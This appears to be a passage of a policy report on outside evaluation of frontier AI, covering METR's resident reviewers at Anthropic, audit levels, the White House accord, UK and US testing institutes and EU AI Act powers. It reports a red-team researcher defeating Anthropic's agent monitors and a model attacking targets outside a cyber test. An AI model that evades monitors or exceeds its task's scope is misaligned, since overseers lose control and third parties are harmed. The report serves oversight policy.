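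Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. Giving up the veto is a real concession, because Anthropic had one over the October review.

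OpenAI also invites in outside evaluators. METR evaluated GPT-5 using a checklist like the one it later sent to Anthropic, and it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment, according to its progress report (METR, 2026). The four research groups that OpenAI admitted to its premises in November more closely resemble Anthropic's resident evaluators.

Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR spent a month assessing the risk that AI agents working inside the four companies would start operating outside the companies' control. METR wrote the assessment itself, which avoids a weakness of the Anthropic reviews, where the reviewer responds to an argument the company has chosen. A reviewer who starts from the developer's case can easily spend two months on its flaws and never ask about something the developer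 left out.

### Grading the audit

"Independently assessed" can mean anything from an exchange of emails about a model to a year of inspections. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues at AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such assessments. The higher the level, the more confident the auditors can be in their conclusion.

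AAL-1, the lowest, offers "limited assurance" about one system. A more extensive audit also covers the company's practices. It requires "gray-box" access, which means that the auditors see some of a system's inner workings as well as its answers. Either can be compared with METR's November assessment:

| | AAL-1 | More extensive audit | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Typically a few weeks | Months at least | About eleven weeks |
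| Access to models | Several versions, through a programming interface | Gray-box | None to unreleased models |
| Documents | Limited non-public information | Extensive, including unredacted safety cases | Private risk report and internal training data |
| Staff | Not a defining feature | Interviews across several functions | Interviews with researchers |
| Monitoring | None specified | Some, continuously | Records and interviews over a fixed period |

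METR's work resembles the more extensive audit in length and use of documents, but not in access to models. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores Anthropic produced for them. A reader who saw only the term "high-access assessment" might not realize this.

The top level, AAL-4, assumes that a company may try to deceive its auditors. They verify continuously and look for active deception, with a full understanding of the company's systems, computing hardware and governance. Brundage and colleagues call the result "treaty-grade", which suggests assurance strong enough for rival states to rely on. None of METR's reviews was meant to catch a company that lied systematically, though the checklist and interview in 2025 were a small step in that direction.

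The scale measures how far to trust an auditor's conclusion, not how safe the model is. An AAL-4 audit could find a model dangerous even though an AAL-1 audit might find nothing wrong with it. A developer that advertised its level without the auditor's findings would tell the public very little about the model's safety.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to evaluation by third parties as part of the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an agreement with the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They also promised an independent board committee to review progress, controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and enough authority for the staff who oversee those controls.

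President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. He also told reporters that it was very hard for somebody from outside to get into such complex models, even though he was announcing outside evaluation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the commitments as a start.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI among the companies.

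The companies make a weaker promise about the board committee's meeting to review compliance. They "will aim" to hold it by the end of January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A hiring deadline is easy to check, and a company that misses it will have to explain why to an administration that wants the agreement to work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Semafor that the meeting gave the agreement more heft, though the report still calls it nonbinding.

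The auditors' task remains vague. The published commitment is to hire someone "to monitor model safety", which could mean a few weeks with one released model or permanent access to everything the company is training. It doesn't specify whether the auditor will judge the risk estimate or only check the company's procedures, nor what the public will get to read. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before anyone had examined a model.

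Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish, and the pledges are voluntary. If a company released a model in February and an auditor reported in June that it had been too dangerous, the company would still have kept every promise that has a deadline. The hiring deadline may require little new from Anthropic, which already has evaluators in its offices, but it requires more from a signatory that has never let any in.

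### Access by consent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the independence rules for accountants would probably bar METR staff with such ties from auditing Anthropic.

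The charge about authority is harder to answer. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails here because a bank can't send its supervisor away. In terms of the four powers from the first section, METR can contest the estimate, but Anthropic still decides whose objections it will hear, sets the limit and controls the release, and it could choose a different reviewer next time.

A company that chooses its own reviewers can benefit just by preferring those whose approach it finds sensible, without bribing or threatening anyone, because reviewers who want to be asked back will know this. METR has received model access and free usage from several AI companies, which it uses in its research as well as its evaluations. An experiment with auditors in another industry, described later, suggests that who selects and pays auditors matters a good deal. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, since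 it published its unfavourable review in May and Anthropic gave it more access afterwards. But one evaluator's good conduct is weaker protection than a rule. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government license the verifiers.

As another protection, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, proposes that evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, rather than try to verify companies' claims. Outside scientists could then form their own views of the risk and tell which evaluators were competent, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks talk of "verifying" is ahead of the science, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify cleanly.

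Cotra acknowledges that some redactions are unavoidable. Those in the November assessment hid most of the key evidence, so the public could judge whether METR was candid about its uncertainty but not whether it had interpreted the evidence correctly. A government body with security clearances might be able to check METR's work without publishing it, but none of the arrangements described here provides for one.

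The best argument for cooperation is that it has so far given outside reviewers better access than compulsion has. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's progress report, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. California's emergency office, by contrast, is entitled only to a summary of Anthropic's assessments of internal use.

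Cooperation also has practical advantages. Employees who regard a reviewer as a colleague may mention problems the reviewer would not have known to ask about, whereas a company under investigation will probably send every question to its lawyers. Brinsa reports that METR got more access in the autumn than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

But this comparison understates what legal compulsion could achieve, because American legislators have barely tried it. SB 53 produces only summaries because it requires nothing more. A law could require resident evaluators on the terms that Anthropic now offers, without giving the company the right to end the arrangement. Some of the informal goodwill might disappear, but evaluators would gain access to developers that would never have volunteered it.

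These reviews also haven't tested what happens when METR and Anthropic disagree about the result. In October 2025, March 2026 and November 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's overall grade but disputed the reasons for it or where a threshold was set. Anthropic could therefore correct its argument, publish the criticism and keep selling its models without overruling METR. If METR concludes that a finished model is too dangerous to release, it will be able to say so publicly, but Anthropic will still decide whether to release it.

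## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that evaluate frontier models. When METR assessed Anthropic's automated R&D in the autumn of 2026, it had no access to the company's unreleased models. The government institutes can measure for themselves some of what METR had to take from the company. That November, the UK institute spent four days testing an unreleased OpenAI model with its cyber safeguards switched off. But neither institute can block a release, and neither has published an estimate of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

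### Two institutes without powers of their own

The UK institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, from a taskforce with a £100 million budget, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. By then it had more than 100 technical staff. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has evaluated frontier AI in areas critical to national security and public safety since it was founded. No Act of Parliament established it, so it has no legal right to see a model, and ministers could close it without passing a law.

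CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and gave it a more industry-friendly mission, and did not need a vote in Congress to do so.

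Several bills would give CAISI a firmer legal footing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish a center on AI by amending a 2020 statute. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) covers CAISI under a title on voluntary standards. A statute of this kind would make the center harder to abolish, but would not by itself oblige a developer to hand over a model. (Other proposals, which come later, would give CAISI binding powers.)

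The institutes help produce the risk estimate, which is the first of the four powers described in the first section. They run tests that a developer has agreed to, report the results to the developer and the rest of government, and publish some of them. They cannot exclude a developer's estimate, set the risk limit or stop a release. In the United States, other officials can act without waiting for CAISI. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, says that the export-control order that suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 did not follow from a systematic evaluation.

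A finding can still have influence. When the UK institute published its latest cyber results on 1 December 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their networks, responded with a warning. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations that AI progress had changed their "risk calculus". The finding was therefore most likely to change the behaviour of people who defend networks. By then OpenAI had already released both models.

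### How much the institutes get to see

The UK's AI Security Institute has good access to OpenAI's models by the standards of outside testers. It examined GPT-6 Astra before the public release on 3 September, with the classifiers that block harmful cyber activity turned off. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model, told only to complete a cyber evaluation, attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. Another AI model simulated the whole scenario, so nothing real could be damaged. The institute had reason to be careful, because one of the year's real incidents of this kind had happened during its own testing.

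This finding is unusual because it concerns a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. It was also unflattering to OpenAI, which still gave the institute its next model two months later. But the public learned of the finding only on 28 September, 25 days after the model's release.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of the model for four days, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published the system card, its account of the model's abilities and risks, on 17 November. The institute had time for one demanding test, partly because it could run an experiment it had already built. It would hardly have had time to notice a strange result, design a new experiment to explain it and argue with OpenAI over what it meant.

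The institute had worse access to models in its early days. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers backed government testing of new models before release, though no law required them to allow it. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not yet given the institute access to their forthcoming models.

Testing close to launch also misses the period when only the developer uses a model. The models behind the Hugging Face attack, for example, were still experimental and unreleased. An institute that first sees a model a week before its release can't warn anyone about an attack that happens before then.

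### The Zero Energy test

The December results come from a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. The range, called Zero Energy, represents the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

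The designers of earlier cyber ranges planted a weak route for models to find. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, a small and weakly defended network called The Last Ones. The Zero Energy range has stronger controls and no planted route. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit a way in by itself.

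Three OpenAI models tried:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, the figure reported in headlines. The institute noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

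Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions, most of which make the result harder to apply to a real company. The range had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding to them. It was smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to navigate. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers had intended. The models had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The next version of the range will separately test starting from outside and starting from a foothold.

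The models also had no internet access, which could have held them back. The institute thinks their abilities probably go further than this test showed.

If the twelve runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are a sample of only one hardened network. More runs on it would not show how the model performs on others. For that, the institute would have to build more ranges, and this one took five months.

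### What the test adds to OpenAI's rating

A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, the ability described in the first section. It also qualifies if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and later confirmed the rating. The Zero Energy result supports the rating on the second criterion. It shows little about the first, because the institute tested one simulated network and not many real ones.

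Earlier outside evidence was less clear. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Three months later the UK institute reported that the same model had beaten a hardened network in every completed run. The two results may be consistent, since the testers used different targets and the institute's setup error gave the models a head start. "Hardened" also has no agreed definition, so assessors have considerable discretion in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold that depends on the word.

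In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models were almost equal at evading detection, at 52% and 51%. The institute found a large improvement from Sol to Astra on Zero Energy, but that test had no defenders to evade. Attacking a well-run company would require skill at both network attacks and evading detection.

The institute's support for the rating is valuable because it came from outside OpenAI. Still, a developer's highest rating is the easiest one to confirm. "Critical" obliges OpenAI to add safeguards, so the company had little reason to exaggerate, although such a rating may also help sell a model to security professionals. An institute would contribute more if it found evidence that a model the developer had rated "High" was "Critical". Zero Energy shows that the UK institute could produce such evidence,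 but not whether a developer would accept it a few days before a launch.

### From a test result to a probability

Converting a "Critical" rating into a chance of catastrophe takes several steps. In the invented example from the first section, the developer multiplied four inputs to get a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. The Zero Energy test is mainly relevant to one of these, the chance that the model's help turns a failed attack into a successful one, which the developer had put at 1%. If the developer raised that to 10% because of the test, its estimate of the yearly risk would rise to 1 in 10,000, exactly the illustrative risk limit.

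Even that step needs judgment, because the test measured how often a model succeeds alone, while the input concerns how much a model helps attackers who would otherwise have failed. Some attackers would have got in without the model, and others would still be caught by the kind of security team that Zero Energy lacked.

The next input is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, which the test leaves out by design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. Most of the evidence about safeguards comes from the developer. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share getting through therefore fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.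 If the developer in the example also cut the share getting through to a fifth, its estimate would fall back from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, and the model would pass.

But the refusal rate per request differs from the share of attackers who fail. Someone who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI also monitors accounts and might cut that person off after the third attempt, or might not notice. Whether the safeguard input should be 2% or 50% depends on such facts, all of which someone could dispute without questioning the institute's twelve successes.

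Capability tests do not measure how many people will attempt an attack. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had yet appeared. By late November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The rise had little to do with the kind of original research that impressed the institute's testers. A forecaster relying only on capability tests would probably have got both the timing and the type of attack wrong.

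The last input is the chance that a successful attack reaches catastrophic scale. Breaking into one research company would normally cause far less harm than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, an assessor would need to know which networks control dangerous equipment, whether one method would work on hundreds of them, and how fast their operators could recover. The people who run power grids and hospitals know more about this than OpenAI or the institute does.

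The NCSC knows about attackers, OpenAI about its safeguards, the institute about the model and the operators about the damage. None of them is responsible for multiplying estimates of the four together. Official reluctance to state probabilities doesn't seem to be the reason, since British officials do publish graded forecasts.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, that means roughly an 80–90% chance. But the forecast is about the direction of a trend, and it could come true without a catastrophe.

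The institute has a decent reason to assess only capability. Anyone can understand 12 successes out of 12, and another team could repeat the experiment. A risk estimate of 1 in 10,000 would rest on contestable assumptions, and an institute that published one might lose some of the trust its measurements have earned. But the release decision requires a view on all four inputs, even if nobody writes it down. If the institute doesn't offer one, the developer's view is the only one available.

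### CAISI's budget and staff

Building Zero Energy took five months of skilled work. Judging by median costs, the successful runs of both Astra models used only about $7,000 of computing in total. The main expense in this kind of testing is paying people who can design a network that the next model won't beat at the first attempt.

CAISI has little money for such people. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, but Roll Call (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026. Federal Budget IQ quotes the same "up to" wording, alongside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research overall. The $15 million and $10 million figures are compatible if NIST adds to CAISI's appropriation from its other funds.

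Most proposals for the center would give it several times as much:

| Source | Proposed yearly budget |
|---|---|
| House bill to establish the center | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, a think tank | Up to $84 million |
| Third Way | At least $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million |

The Institute for Progress (IFP) based its figure on the tasks the government has given CAISI. IFP allots $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to monitoring AI and running evaluations, $10.2 million to sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. These total $52 million, and the rest covers computing, contractors and other staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger body with its own high-security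 computing facilities, which would cost a further $155–275 million to set up.

People in both parties support more funding. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, has called for $100 million a year, and the first draft of the Great American AI Act proposed the same amount. In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, called the $20 million in his own House bill "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The committee's chairman said he also favoured a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill.

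That bill would only have authorised the $100 million. Congress has to appropriate the money separately each year. In June 2026, the House and Senate were still working on separate versions of the fiscal 2027 budget, according to slides from NIST (2026), so the larger sums remained proposals.

Pay is a harder problem than the total suggests. Ordinary federal salaries stop at a little under $200,000 a year, whereas an experienced researcher at a leading developer can earn more than $1 million, mostly in shares. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for fifteen people and leave nothing for computers. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also cites slow hiring and the low prestige of government jobs as obstacles. It suggests special pay authorities and a reserve of specialists who could help the government while keeping their private careers.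 A reserve would bring in expertise quickly, but some of its members would presumably be assessing their own employers or their employers' rivals.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Elizabeth Kelly, who led the center under its earlier name, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Agreements with developers depend partly on personal trust, and each new director has to rebuild some of it.

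### Candour or dependence

Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that the UK institute, without any legal power, got access to two OpenAI models before release, with safeguards removed, and was free to publish results that embarrassed the company. A developer that feared a ban might hand over only what the law required and contest every finding. In return for access, a government institute can offer testing that draws on classified knowledge of weapons and hostile states, which a developer can't buy. Unlike a private auditor, it also doesn't depend on developers' fees.

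Sexton objects that developers can withdraw at any time, which the United States would not tolerate from makers of medicines or nuclear technology. OpenAI's work with the UK institute does not refute this, because a company that benefits from cooperating has no reason to leave. But a developer that expected a bad result could decline the test or send the model too late for the findings to matter.

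Dependence may also affect which questions an institute asks. Zero Energy has so far tested only OpenAI's models. The institute expects to test other developers' models, but until it does, nobody can use the range to tell whether OpenAI's are the most dangerous. Both institutes also face political pressure. They sit in departments that are supposed to help their countries' AI industries grow, and a minister courting a developer's investment might prefer that an institute say less about risks.

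A legal right to a minimum testing period would remove much of this dependence without giving the institute a veto. Thirty days with each new frontier model, for example, would give the institute time to follow up a surprising result and publish it before launch. This would be a considerable burden at the current pace of releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, planned its successor for October and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so thirty days would have taken up much of the gap between models.

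## The European Union's AI Office and its scientific panel

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Union has a legal right to examine a frontier model whether or not the developer agrees. The 2024 AI Act gives this right to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which exercises it through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine it for refusing. But the developer still estimates the risk and writes the standard that the estimate has to meet. By early December the Commission had only asked companies for information.

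### From a list of risks to a decision

Article 55 of the Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but gives little detail on how. The detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission published in July 2025 after appointing independent experts to lead the drafting. The Code sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Signatories rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, although following it is not conclusive proof. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must find another way to show that they meet them.

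The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk. It has no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage in dollars, and it includes harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, provided the harm comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely.

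The developer makes nearly all the decisions in the process:

| Step | What the developer must produce | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risks | A list of systemic risks, with scenarios | The Code fixes four risks; the developer decides on any others |
| Test the model | State-of-the-art evaluations | The developer, plus an outside evaluator unless an exception applies |
| Model and estimate each risk | A probability and a severity | The developer |
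| Set acceptance criteria | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | The developer |
| Proceed or stop | A finding that the risks are acceptable | The developer |
| Report | A safety framework and a Model Report | The AI Office receives both and can object |

The four fixed risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A developer cannot leave one of these out on the grounds that it seems far-fetched. It also draws up its own list of other risks, taking account of past incidents and information from the AI Office and its scientific panel. It then writes scenarios for each risk, in whatever number and detail is "appropriate".

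Next the developer gathers evidence, including tests of the model and material that doesn't depend on it, such as incident records and expert interviews. It works out how the harm could happen and estimates how probable and how severe it would be. Under the Code, it can express the estimate as a range of percentages and euros, a grade such as "moderate", or a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact". In the invented example from the first section, the developer and the outsider could both file "unlikely" and "high impact", even though their figures differ a hundredfold.

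The acceptance criteria are much like the capability thresholds that developers already use. A signatory defines tiers for each risk, mainly by what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that its current model hasn't reached. It describes the safeguards that each tier requires and forecasts when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must also explain why the criteria keep the risk acceptable, though neither the Act nor the Code specifies how much risk is acceptable.

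The Code requires a safety margin but specifies only that it be "appropriate". The margin has to allow for abilities that a model might gain after testing, abilities that testing failed to bring out, and safeguards that attackers might get around. Suppose the developer in the example had adopted the illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000 a year with a tenfold margin. Its estimate of 1 in 100,000 would just pass. But reasonable people disagree about this model's risk by a factor of a hundred, and a hundredfold margin would require an estimate of 1 in a million or lower, so the model would fail.

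A signatory may develop a model, use it in-house or sell it only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take whatever steps are necessary, which may mean withholding, restricting or recalling the model, then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

### What officials get to read

The AI Office receives the developer's full safety framework within five business days of the developer's final approval. It also receives a Model Report for each model, redacted only where national security law requires it.

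Some of the required contents would be useful to a sceptical reader. The developer must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a model whose full abilities the testers have drawn out. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. An official could read these to see whether the model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the skill or because the testers had set it up badly.

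The weakness is that the office may first see the estimate on the day of release, because the Model Report is due "by the time" the model goes on the market. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, provided the developer immediately sends an interim version with its justification. Those three weeks are about half the time between some of OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026. A developer normally updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

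The public sees less, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and reports, with sensitive material removed, only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### When outsiders must test the model

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must normally have independent evaluators test it, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and experience in testing models. They must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in their management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control.

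The developer has to give them adequate time, computing power and access, including, where appropriate, the text of the model's reasoning and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. The UK institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, so its test alone would fall well short of that.

Under one of two exceptions, the developer needs no outside evaluator for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must already have gone through the full process or been on the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and must not create a materially different scenario of harm.

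This exception spares the developer from repeating outside tests on a cut-down version of an existing product, which seems sensible. It should rarely cover a new flagship model, since developers build flagships to score higher. But the developer makes the comparison itself and may disregard small gains in capability that it believes do not materially raise the risk. After several small releases, a model could be appreciably more capable than the last one an outsider tested.

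The other exception applies when a developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The developer may then go ahead without them, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk and justify the omission to the AI Office. Because few people can do this work, the exception could matter a good deal. A developer that offered unattractive terms might honestly report that nobody suitable had come forward.

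Under the Code, the developer decides whether to proceed, even when it uses outside evaluators. It chooses the evaluators, explains its choice, and tells the AI Office whether and how their findings affected its decision. It must also give the Office any available reports from them, subject to confidentiality. If an evaluator concluded that the risk was 1 in 1,000, the developer could still release the model, but the evaluator's report should reach officials who have the power to intervene.

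After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow rules on security and disclosure. It normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

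### The powers behind the Code

The Code would be a voluntary promise like those in the White House accord if the Act did not stand behind it. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the articles that took effect together in August 2026:

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information from a developer |
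| 92 | Evaluate a model, require access to it, and appoint independent experts to do the work |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Few of these models are still at the frontier.

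In 2026 EU legislators amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. Gao reports that it postponed the rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to select staff, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also added bans on AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The powers over general-purpose models still took effect on the original date.

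The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to determine whether the developer has complied with the Act when the developer's documents do not settle this. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and it can appoint experts from the scientific panel. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, for which the Act requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A developer can be fined for ignoring such a measure, refusing access to its model or giving misleading answers to a formal request.

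For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million. California's is $1 million per violation.

A developer has several chances to contest a finding. A procedural regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, covers how the AI Office gets access to a model and selects experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it also lets the developer respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings and see the case file. The EU's Court of Justice can review any fine. People who think a developer's estimate is too low have weaker rights. They can complain to the AI Office, and insiders can use its whistleblower channel, but nobody outside the Commission can make it open a case.

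The Commission's power to act before a release is less certain. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, the Act exempts research, and a developer might argue that a model still in testing is research. In any case, a developer that has filed its reports does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

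### The scientific panel

The AI Office can draw on 60 outside experts, whom the European Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes them as having experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) asked for up-to-date scientific or technical knowledge and specified that members serve in a personal capacity. At least four-fifths should be nationals of EU countries or of others closely associated with the EU, which leaves at most twelve places for everyone else. Because the rule concerns nationality and not residence, a French researcher at an American university would count towards the four-fifths. This makes the rule less restrictive for a field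 centred on California and London.

Panel members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. These rules are stricter than any that apply to METR. The ban also excludes many of the people who know most about current models, because they work for developers. It covers only the term of office, so members could still be influenced by the hope of a job with a provider afterwards.

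The panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert must give the provider's contact point, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the Commission may then use its powers to investigate. The Commission may also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which brings it under Article 55, but it is not obliged to do either.

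The panel could use an alert to give the Commission a competing estimate. The list of required contents doesn't prevent the panel from stating, for example, that it estimates the yearly risk from a model at 1 in 1,000 and explaining how it reached that figure. A signatory to the Code would also have to take relevant information from the panel into account when identifying risks. But nobody would have to compare the panel's figure with a limit, because under the Code the developer checks its own estimate against its own criteria. The panel's figure would affect a release only if the Commission found it persuasive enough to evaluate the model or order a restriction.

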